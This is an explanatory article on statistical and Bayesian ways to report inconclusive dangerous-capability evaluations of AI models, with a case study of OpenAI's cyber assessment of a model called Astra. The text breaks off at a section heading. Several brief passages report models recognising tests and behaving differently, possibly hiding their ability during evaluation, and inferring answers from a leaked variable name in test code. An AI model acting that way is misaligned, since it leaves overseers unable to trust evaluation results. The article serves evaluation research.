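# Representing inconclusive results of dangerous-capability evaluations: probabilities and belief functions

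## What makes a dangerous-capability evaluation inconclusive

A dangerous-capability evaluation is one or more tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could lead to severe harm. Typical examples are helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and doing AI research without human direction. Developers run these evaluations during training and before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run some of their own. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

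A dangerous-capability evaluation is inconclusive when the testers did not see the capability, or saw only signs of it, but still cannot say that the model lacks it. An evaluator can report such a result as a single probability or as a belief function, which records how much of the evidence supports a claim, how much supports the opposite, and how much supports neither. The better choice depends partly on why the result is inconclusive.

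### What the tests measure and what a threshold triggers

According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, a skilled model is dangerous only if it weakens something that currently keeps a particular actor from causing harm by a particular route. Advice on laboratory methods, for example, adds little for a trained virologist. It could help a beginner more, though the beginner would still lack materials and practice.

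*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common evaluation designs. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think an actor needs to cause the harm, such as practical work with biological materials in a "wet lab". In a threat simulation, testers stage a large part of the harmful task with safe substitutes and may compare people who have the model with people who do not. Threat simulations are the most realistic of the three, but they need so many resources that developers cannot run one for every model.

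A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes.

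If testers miss a capability, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while if they see one that isn't there, users face unnecessary restrictions. Strong cyber safeguards can misclassify legitimate work as misuse and block it. OpenAI acknowledged this side effect when it first classified a model as Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

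An evaluation result is inconclusive if it neither rules a capability in (shows, to a stated standard, that the model has it) nor rules it out (shows, to a stated standard, that the model lacks it).

Whether an evaluation rules out a dangerous capability depends heavily on the threshold used. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical-level safeguards for biology because it scored below the company's thresholds on all four of its current tests of advanced biological design. On one of them, which asks the model to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function, Astra's best score was 0.40 and the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It described the task as difficult, and another panel might have chosen a different number.

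### Why successes and failures carry unequal weight

A single success can show that a model is able to break into a certain kind of system, provided that the testers can reproduce the success and confirm that it was genuine. A null result, in which the model never shows the capability, cannot be as conclusive, because the model might succeed on the next attempt or with better instructions. It only limits how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do, since further training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more.

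The proviso about earning the success matters because a test can accidentally reveal information about the answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate molecules bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some interim versions of the model worked out from a variable name in the test software that exactly one did. OpenAI has since retired the test.

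When a threshold includes a success rate, an evaluation can be inconclusive even if the model sometimes succeeds. One success in 40 attempts proves that the model can do the task, but leaves open whether it does so at least 5% of the time.

Testers often cannot run the dangerous task itself, for legal or safety reasons, so they use a proxy, an easier or safer test whose result they take as a sign of the dangerous capability. Passing an easy proxy does not settle whether the model has the capability, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work correctly and still be unable to guide anyone through it. A clear failure counts against the capability if the harm requires the tested skill and the testers got the best out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes performance well below expert level as evidence of this kind, but warns that experts may misidentify which skill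 is the bottleneck, in which case a model that fails the test could still contribute to the harm in some other way.

### Five sources of an open result

The simplest reason an evaluation is inconclusive is that the model made too few attempts. If a model completes a task in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails ten in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Testers would therefore record a null result more often than not, even though the model has the capability. More attempts would make this less likely but would take more time and computing power.

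An evaluation can also be inconclusive when the model passes a proxy test, and repeating the test does not resolve this. Astra answered 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, receiving credit only when it selected every true statement and no false one. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a problem from a written description, but it does not establish whether a beginner with access to the model could do the laboratory work. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and notes that laboratory studies may ultimately change that conclusion.

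A third source is doubt about elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. When elicitation falls short, a low score may understate the model's ability. Refusals are a common cause. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert line of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them fully. When OpenAI counted every such response as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so the test doesn't establish whether it reaches the expert line.

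Separate tests sometimes disagree. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A wet-lab trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed multi-stage work. Both findings can be true, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills, and because a trial can miss an effect too small for its sample size to detect. An evaluator who must give one answer about biological risk still has to decide how much weight each study deserves. Astra's biology results also disagree, though less sharply. The model exceeded OpenAI's cutoff on three tests for the High threshold and fell short on the fourth, even after the correction for refusals.

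The last source of inconclusive results is a score at the ceiling of the test. OpenAI used to check for High cyber capability with CVE-Bench and a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. It retired both before the Astra assessment because they had become saturated, meaning the best models scored at or near the maximum. A model that is just good enough to get a full score and one that is far stronger get the same result, so a full score cannot help separate High from Critical.

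### From "cannot rule out" to Critical: GPT-6 Astra

Astra's cyber assessment went from an open result to a positive one in less than four weeks. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability stayed the same throughout. A model meets that definition if it can either find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

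In the first public statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments, but named no test and published no score. Without waiting for a firmer result, it tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. The finding was still open on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

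OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations since the earlier assessment, and this time it described some of them.

One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning them into attacks. Astra scored 100%. This is weak evidence for the Critical threshold because the test supplies the flaws, whereas the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet. A perfect score also doesn't show how much further the model could go. OpenAI suspected contamination as well, meaning that the material had been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

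OpenAI then built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. During these tasks, it found and used two zero-days. That result is more relevant to the threshold, because the model could not have memorized flaws that were not yet public.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real, widely used software. OpenAI's own security experts supervised the trials for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which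 it did in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

These trials come close to meeting the requirements for ruling in the capability. They involved unknown flaws, real targets and no human guidance, and a success held up when the experts made the conditions stricter. Some judgement is still needed, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the trials that OpenAI describes in detail cover one browser and one operating system. In independent tests by the security lab Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.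 OpenAI based its decision on the evidence as a whole.

The public evidence therefore changed from unnamed preliminary evaluations in August to specific attacks on specific kinds of target by early September. Neither announcement dates the individual tests, so an outside reader cannot tell how many of the results OpenAI already had on 7 August.

### Whether current tests can rule a capability out

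Astra's evaluators could show that a capability was present by observing successes, but evaluators have no equivalent way to show that one is absent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), states that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". It came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes.

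What a model can do depends heavily on context, including the tools and software around it, and people often discover abilities only after release. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and then behave differently. The worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. Bengio and colleagues also report that multiple developers say their evaluations no longer rule out high levels of biological misuse risk.

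The Consensus draws on published research and participants' comments, so it offers informed opinion rather than new experimental evidence, and its claims are general. The Frontier Model Forum holds that, for a model well behind the most advanced ones, comparison with an older model can usually establish that it has not reached a threshold. This differs from the Consensus less than it seems to, because the Forum is asking whether the risk is low enough to proceed, a less demanding standard than proof that a capability is absent. The Forum also accepts that such comparisons become less reliable as a model approaches the threshold, which is where most of the difficult decisions arise.

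### A running example

Many of the relevant numbers are unpublished in real cases such as Astra's, so we use an invented case to compare different ways of recording the same inconclusive result.

Let D be the claim that a model completes a certain harmful expert task in at least 5% of attempts. The alternative, "not D", is that its success rate is practically zero. A real model could succeed in 1% or 2% of attempts, but leaving out such cases keeps the arithmetic short.

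The testers give the model 40 attempts at the task, and it fails every one. They estimate a 0.7 chance that their set-up would have elicited the capability if the model had it. This estimate applies to the set-up as a whole, not to each attempt, because the same tools were used throughout. If those tools were wrong for the task, the testers would have learned nothing from another 40 attempts with them. The testers also know that the model outscores experts on a test of related knowledge.

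An evaluator could not rule D in on this evidence, because the model has never completed the task. To rule D out, the evaluator would have to accept a test with at least a three in ten chance of missing the capability. The 40 failures are evidence against D, though doubt about elicitation weakens that evidence. The knowledge test result is some evidence for D, but the test is only a proxy, and its score can't be converted into a success rate on the harmful task.

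Suppose that an evaluator weighs all this and reports that a weakly tested model is "50% likely dangerous". A colleague might give the same figure for a model that nobody has tested, having no reason to lean either way. The figure could also describe a model with a great deal of strong evidence, half of it pointing to the capability and half against. A regulator would want better elicitation for the first model, an initial test of the second, and an explanation of the conflicting evidence for the third. Even if 50% is a fair summary of each case, it leaves out how much evidence there is and whether that evidence conflicts.

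## What repeated failures in a test can prove

The model in the running example failed all 40 attempts at the harmful task. An evaluator can use these failures to calculate an upper limit on the model's success rate, or to measure the strength of the evidence against D, the claim that the rate is at least 5%. Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. For now, both also leave aside the doubt about elicitation.

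### An upper bound on the success rate

Let p be the model's true success rate. The model fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the success rate, the less probable an unbroken run of failures becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the success rate at which such a run would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

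upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 failures, the bound is 7.2%. Success rates between 5% and 7.2% are therefore compatible with the result, so the evaluator cannot rule out D at 95% confidence, even if the elicitation was perfect.

To rule D out, the testers would need 59 failures and no successes, which would bring the bound below 5%. A model that succeeds in exactly 5% of attempts has a 5.1% probability of failing 58 times in a row and a 4.9% probability of failing 59 times in a row.

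The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n. For 40 failures the rule gives 7.5%, slightly above the exact figure.

The usual formula for a standard error doesn't work when a model fails every attempt. It uses the observed success rate, which is zero, so it gives an error of zero, as if 40 failures had proved that the model could never succeed. Evaluators should also say whether their bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, which raises the upper bound on the success rate after 40 failures to 8.8%. Getting that bound below 5% then takes 72 failures.

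### What the bound does not mean

The 7.2% figure is an upper bound on the model's success rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% describes the method. If evaluators used it on many models, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this model's true rate is below 7.2%. A probability for this particular model also requires a prior, the probability that the evaluator gave to D before seeing the result.

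The 40 failures are not evidence for D just because they fall short of the 95% standard. If the standard is lowered to 85% confidence, the same failures give a bound of 4.6%, which would rule D out.

The bound also holds only under the conditions of the test, which here include the testers' prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. An evaluator can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but the model might do much better on real tasks, which do not come from it.

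Similarly, the wet-lab trial with 153 participants found no significant effect, but this does not show that there was none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data show that any effect falls within a range the researchers defined in advance as too small to matter. Because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, it also recommends enough participants for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. Under an equivalence test, the trial would be evidence of safety only if its results ruled out every effect large enough to worry about.

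### How strongly the failures count against D

A confidence bound shows which success rates the evaluator can reject, but it does not compare D with a specific alternative. That comparison requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if D is true divided by its probability if D is false. If the ratio is 1, the result is equally probable either way and provides no evidence about D. A ratio below 1 is evidence against D, and the evidence is stronger the closer the ratio is to zero.

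If the model succeeds in exactly 5% of attempts, it fails all 40 with probability 0.95^40, or 0.13. A model that never succeeds is certain to fail all 40, so the likelihood ratio is also 0.13. The failures are therefore almost eight times as probable if the model lacks the capability. D also covers success rates above 5%, but 5% is the rate most favourable to D because higher rates make 40 failures less probable. At 10%, for example, the probability is only 0.015.

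The ratio changes if the alternative is a model that sometimes succeeds. A model with a success rate of 2.5% fails all 40 attempts with probability 0.36, so the ratio rises to 0.13/0.36, or 0.35. If the alternative has a success rate of 4%, the ratio is 0.66, and the failures are only weak evidence. An evaluator who reports a likelihood ratio must therefore state the alternative, because the strength of the evidence depends on it.

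For the same reason, ruling out D at 95% confidence may do little to distinguish a model just above the threshold from one well below it. After 59 failures, the ratio is 0.05 against a model that never succeeds, but 0.22 against one that succeeds in 2.5% of attempts.

Doubt about elicitation weakens the evidence further. The testers in the running example estimated a 0.7 chance that their set-up would bring out the capability. Suppose that a model with the capability fails every attempt if the set-up does not bring it out. The probability of 40 failures if D is true is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.13, or 0.39. The likelihood ratio against a model that never succeeds is therefore 0.39 instead of 0.13.

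More attempts cannot bring this ratio below 0.3, because the 0.3 chance of a faulty set-up remains. With perfect elicitation, 40 failures would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than any number of failures with the present set-up. The testers would therefore learn more by improving the set-up than by repeating the test.

### Kaur's limit on what a clean result can show

If a harm is very rare, even a large test may provide little evidence about it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean result (one with no harmful outputs) can provide. Kaur works at the security company APIsec, and parts of the paper favour skilled attack campaigns over larger fixed benchmarks. But the calculations are elementary, and readers can check them. Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 article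 on medical statistics by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a limit on how many trials the testers can afford. The odds are the probability of elevated risk divided by the probability of acceptable risk. Let p be the rate of harmful outputs under elevated risk and rp the rate under acceptable risk, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. A clean result in n trials then has this likelihood ratio:

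[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The ceiling for evidence of safety is the absolute value of this ratio's logarithm at the largest feasible n. Kaur uses logarithms to base 2, so one bit of evidence halves or doubles the odds. In a capability test, a success at the dangerous task corresponds to a harmful output. With p = 5%, r = 0.5 and n = 40, the formula gives the ratio of 0.35 calculated above.

Solving the formula for n gives how large a clean test must be to shift the odds by a chosen factor. In Kaur's main examples, r is 0.5, so the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated one.

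| Elevated harm rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

At a 1% harm rate, AdvBench, an existing benchmark of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content, is large enough that it could divide the odds by 10 if every response were harmless. At 0.1%, the same result would give a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which barely shifts the odds. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on 520 prompts about 59% of the time.

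Kaur then assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the elevated harm rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any chemical, biological or nuclear harm is this rare, because researchers have largely not measured those rates. For harms rarer than that, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

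The derivation is sound, and the sample sizes follow from the formula. But they are the sizes needed to distinguish a harm rate of p from half of p, which is demanding. Testers need only half as many trials to distinguish a rate of p from a model that never produces the harm. In that comparison, 69 clean trials would halve the odds of a 1% rate, and 230 would divide them by 10. The lowest rate whose odds could be halved by 100,000 clean trials also falls by half, to about 0.0007%.

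#### A clean result against one observed harm

Kaur also compares a clean result with a test in which exactly one output is harmful. That single harm has a likelihood ratio of (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1). The first factor counts towards elevated risk, because a harmful output is 1/r times as probable at the higher rate. The second counts towards acceptable risk, because the other n − 1 outputs were harmless. The clean result and the single harm carry equal weight when p is approximately:

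ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful output when the rate is above 0.13%, and weaker below it. Kaur finds that at a 1% rate, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the harmful output.

In this last comparison, both results can be evidence of safety. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs on 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence that the rate is lower. Seeing none is stronger evidence of the same thing. Kaur notes that a single harm is evidence of elevated risk only when p is below about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs opposing evidence from a single harm only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

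Trials without a success cannot cancel out a confirmed success when the question is whether the model can do the task at all. In the running example, one genuine success would disprove the simplified "not D" but would not establish D.

Kaur also addresses this separate question, and argues that a null result provides almost no evidence about it, however many attempts the testers make. That is true only when the expected number of successes is small. A model that succeeds 5% of the time should succeed about twice in 40 attempts, so 40 failures are evidence against that rate.

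#### Better tests instead of more prompts

The same formula applies to attack campaigns in which experts adapt each prompt to the model's previous answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because its prompts depend on each other. The evidence then depends on how often the campaign would produce the harm from a dangerous model and how often from an acceptable one.

If these chances are 90% and 10%, a single campaign that finds nothing divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the chances are instead 90% and 85%, five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one campaign of the first kind. Kaur chose these figures as illustrations and did not measure them.

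To estimate the first chance, testers can run their procedure on a reference model that they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The 0.7 in the running example is this kind of estimate, and the testers could check it with a reference model. The check would overestimate the chance of detection if the model under evaluation recognised the test and hid its ability while the reference model did not.

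### Testing directly for absence

An evaluator may need to decide whether a capability is below a threshold, not only measure how far the evidence shifts the odds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats this decision as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator presumes that the success rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects that presumption only if the number of successes is improbably low.

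In the running example, a model at the 5% threshold has a 13% chance of failing all 40 attempts. That is above the usual 5% significance cutoff, so the test does not reject the presumption. When there are no successes, this test and the upper confidence bound always agree, and both require 59 failures to reject it.

A test must also have enough power, which here means a good chance of concluding that the capability is absent when it is. Suppose that a model's true success rate is 1%, well below the threshold. If the testers make 59 attempts and allow no successes, the model passes only 55% of the time. Allowing one success while still limiting the risk of clearing a model at the threshold to 5% would require 93 attempts. The model with the 1% rate would pass that test 76% of the time.

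Testers have to choose between these designs before they see the results. If they plan 59 attempts but extend the test to 93 after seeing one success, a model with a 5% success rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, which lets testers check the results after every attempt without this problem. The test updates a likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

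A test of fixed length needs 181 attempts to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 1% rate with at most a 5% chance of error either way. By the standard approximation, a sequential test needs a little over 100 on average if the true rate is 1%, and it can stop after 72 failures in a row. After only 40, the testers would have to continue.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) is about a related tool, the confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the testers stop. The method uses earlier models' results to choose questions that narrow the interval quickly. It estimates performance on a fixed set of questions, so the interval does not cover dangerous tasks outside that set.

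Testing several capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for this. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and a total permitted error of 5%, each test is allowed an error of 0.5%. For a 5% threshold, this raises the number of failures needed for each capability from 59 to 104.

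*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against strict corrections of this kind because they can hide real risks. The two recommendations differ because the tests start from opposite presumptions. In a study of whether AI helps people cause harm, researchers usually presume no effect, so a stricter test makes a danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume that the capability is present, so a stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe.

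Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative findings at the thresholds the accompanying policy claims imply. The abstract does not name those evaluations, so readers cannot tell from it which developers' conclusions are in doubt.

### From one task to many

The calculations so far concern repeated attempts at a single task, while real evaluations use many tasks, some more dangerous than others. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) was an early attempt to model this. It places tests on a single scale of danger and gives each level a sensitivity, the rate at which its tests detect a system that has reached that level. The system's estimated danger is the highest level the tests detect.

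In this model, a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance of missing that a system has crossed a threshold is e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. To keep that chance at 5%, S must be about 3, the same number as in the rule of three. A system that has only just crossed the threshold is easy to miss, because few tests lie between the threshold and its true level.

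Bova and colleagues used simulations to show how gaps in testing lead evaluators to underestimate danger and notice late when a system has crossed a threshold. Their results are theoretical, and they acknowledged that measuring the sensitivity of real tests would be difficult.

Evaluators may also want to draw conclusions about tasks they did not test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks, and finds that this depends on whether the claim is about average performance or every possible case.

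Average performance is the easier case because testers can estimate it by choosing tasks at random from the family, without knowing how the model works. If they want a reliable estimate for each of several unrelated settings, the number of tests they need grows in proportion to the number of settings. When the settings overlap, one test can provide information about several, so the total can be much smaller.

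Claims about every possible case are much harder to support. In their proof, Wu and colleagues compare two programs. One never produces a certain output, while the other produces it only for a small block of inputs at an unknown position. If there are about a million possible inputs, the block contains 101 of them, and an evaluator can try 2,500, the evaluator has at most about a one in four chance of hitting the block. Otherwise the two programs give identical results, so no analysis can tell them apart. Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is the same until the evaluator finds the block.

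In the running example, D concerns how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts at one task, so the 40 failures limit how high that rate could plausibly be under the test conditions. They are much weaker evidence that no prompt could get the model to complete the task.

Wu and colleagues proved their negative result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They expect a similar result for neural networks but have not proved it. The result applies only when testers know nothing useful about the program's structure. For some restricted types of program, any incorrect version gives wrong answers on half of all inputs, so a few random tests are very likely to expose it.

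## Giving the capability a probability

A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift the odds of D. To work out how probable D is, an evaluator also needs a prior and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule on the 40 failures

Bayes' rule is simplest when it uses odds, here the probability of D divided by the probability of not D:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

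An evaluator with a prior of 0.5 starts with odds of 1. If the elicitation were perfect, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1285 (rounded to 0.13 earlier), so the odds after 40 failures would also be 0.1285. The probability of D is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it would fall from 0.5 to 0.1285/1.1285, or about 0.11.

The 0.3 chance that the set-up would have missed the capability raises the likelihood ratio to 0.39. The probability of D is then 0.39/1.39, or 0.28, more than twice what it would be without that chance.

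Most of that 0.28 comes from doubt about the set-up. The probability that the model has the capability but the set-up failed to bring it out is 0.22. The probability that the model has the capability and the set-up worked, but all 40 attempts failed by chance, is 0.06. More failed attempts would reduce only the 0.06, so D would still have a probability of 0.23 after an unlimited number of them.

This calculation leaves out the model's high score on the knowledge test. An evaluator could include that score in the prior or treat it as a separate result with its own likelihood ratio, but doing both would count the same evidence twice.

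### How much the prior matters

The prior of 0.5 was only a convenient starting point. An evaluator who has seen many similar models fail at the task might start at 0.1, while one impressed by the knowledge test might start at 0.9.

| Prior for D | After 40 failures, perfect elicitation | After 40 failures, 0.7 chance of elicitation | After unlimited failures, 0.7 chance of elicitation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
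| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

After including their doubt about elicitation, the two evaluators give the capability probabilities of 0.04 and 0.78. They agree about everything that happened in the test, yet the first could reasonably treat the model as safe and the second could reasonably treat it as dangerous.

Enough data usually lead people with different priors to similar probabilities. If the elicitation were perfect, 100 failures would reduce even the prior of 0.9 to about 0.05. With the present set-up, the evaluators would still disagree after a million failures, because the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.3.

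### A distribution over the success rate

So far, the calculation has allowed only two success rates, 5% and zero. An evaluator can instead spread the prior over every rate from 0% to 100%, then add up the probability at or above 5%.

A uniform prior treats all rates as equally probable. If the elicitation is perfect, then after 40 failures the probability that the rate is at least 5% is 0.95^41, or 0.12. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.04.

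Both priors favor D before any testing, although they look neutral. The uniform prior gives D a probability of 0.95, because 95% of the scale lies above the threshold, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 0.86.

If the evaluator allows for a faulty set-up, these high starting points keep the probability of D high even after 40 failures, at 0.91 with the uniform prior and 0.72 with the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior makes high success rates so probable that a working set-up would have only a 1 in 41 chance of producing 40 failures, whereas a faulty one would always produce them. The failures therefore raise the probability of a faulty set-up from 0.3 to 0.95. Since a faulty set-up provides no information about the model's success rate, the probability of D stays close to its starting value.

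Few evaluators would consider a 90% success rate on an expert task as probable as a rate close to zero. A more realistic prior might assign a probability of 0.5 to the model never succeeding and spread the other 0.5 evenly over rates from 5% to 100%. With perfect elicitation, 40 failures would then reduce D to 0.003. With the 0.3 chance of a faulty set-up, they would reduce it to 0.23, not far below the 0.28 from the two-rate version. The result depends much more on the prior probability that the model cannot do the task at all than on how the evaluator spreads the rest.

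### The weight of the evidence

A distribution over the success rate can also show how much evidence there is. Suppose one model succeeds in 2 of 40 attempts and another in 50 of 1,000, so both have an observed rate of 5%. With a uniform prior and perfect elicitation, the 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability, is 1.5% to 16.5% for the first model and 3.8% to 6.5% for the second.

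Most of this information disappears if the evaluator reports only the probability of D, which is 0.66 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. A reader could not tell from these two figures that one is based on 25 times as much data as the other.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called this missing quantity the weight of evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. The number of attempts roughly measures weight when chance is the only source of uncertainty, but it is a poor measure when the set-up is in doubt. Keynes also doubted that every probability can be given a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts.

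The 0.7 chance of successful elicitation can itself rest on more or less evidence. Suppose one evaluator has checked the set-up on many reference models and is confident in the figure. Another thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1, which averages 0.7. Both get a probability of 0.28 for D, because the calculation uses only the average. But the second evaluator would learn much more from a further check of the set-up. If the chance turned out to be 0.4, the probability of D would rise to 0.39, and if it turned out to be 1, the probability would fall to 0.11.

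A defender of probabilities can reply that the evaluator's full model still contains this information, including the uncertainty about the set-up, and that the evaluator loses it only by reporting a single figure. This is a good reply if the evaluator has real grounds for the distributions in the model, but if those are guesses too, the full model gives precise probabilities that nobody has grounds for.

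### Sets of priors

An evaluator with no good reason to prefer a prior of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 can apply Bayes' rule to every prior in a set and report the range of results. For priors from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of D after the 40 failures ranges from 0.04 to 0.78.

This is a form of imprecise probability, which researchers use in fields including statistics, philosophy and behavioural economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. The statistician Peter Walley developed much of its theory in a 1991 book. The usual motivation, according to Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, is that evidence is often too thin to justify one exact probability, so the set should include every probability function compatible with it.

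#### Why complete ignorance prevents learning

No test result could ever narrow a set that contains every prior between 0 and 1, yet an evaluator who knows nothing about D would seem to need that set.

For example, the probability of D could still be 0.99 after the 40 failures. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99, and dividing by the likelihood ratio of 0.39 gives prior odds of about 254, or a prior of 0.996. That prior is in the set, so 0.99 is still in the range. In the same way, a prior of 0.025 leads to 0.01. There is a suitable prior for any other figure, and for any likelihood ratio above zero, so the range runs from 0 to 1 both before and after the test, however many times the model fails.

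According to *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), Walley proved a version of this result that holds for any type and amount of data. Philosophers call the problem belief inertia.

#### Smaller sets that do learn

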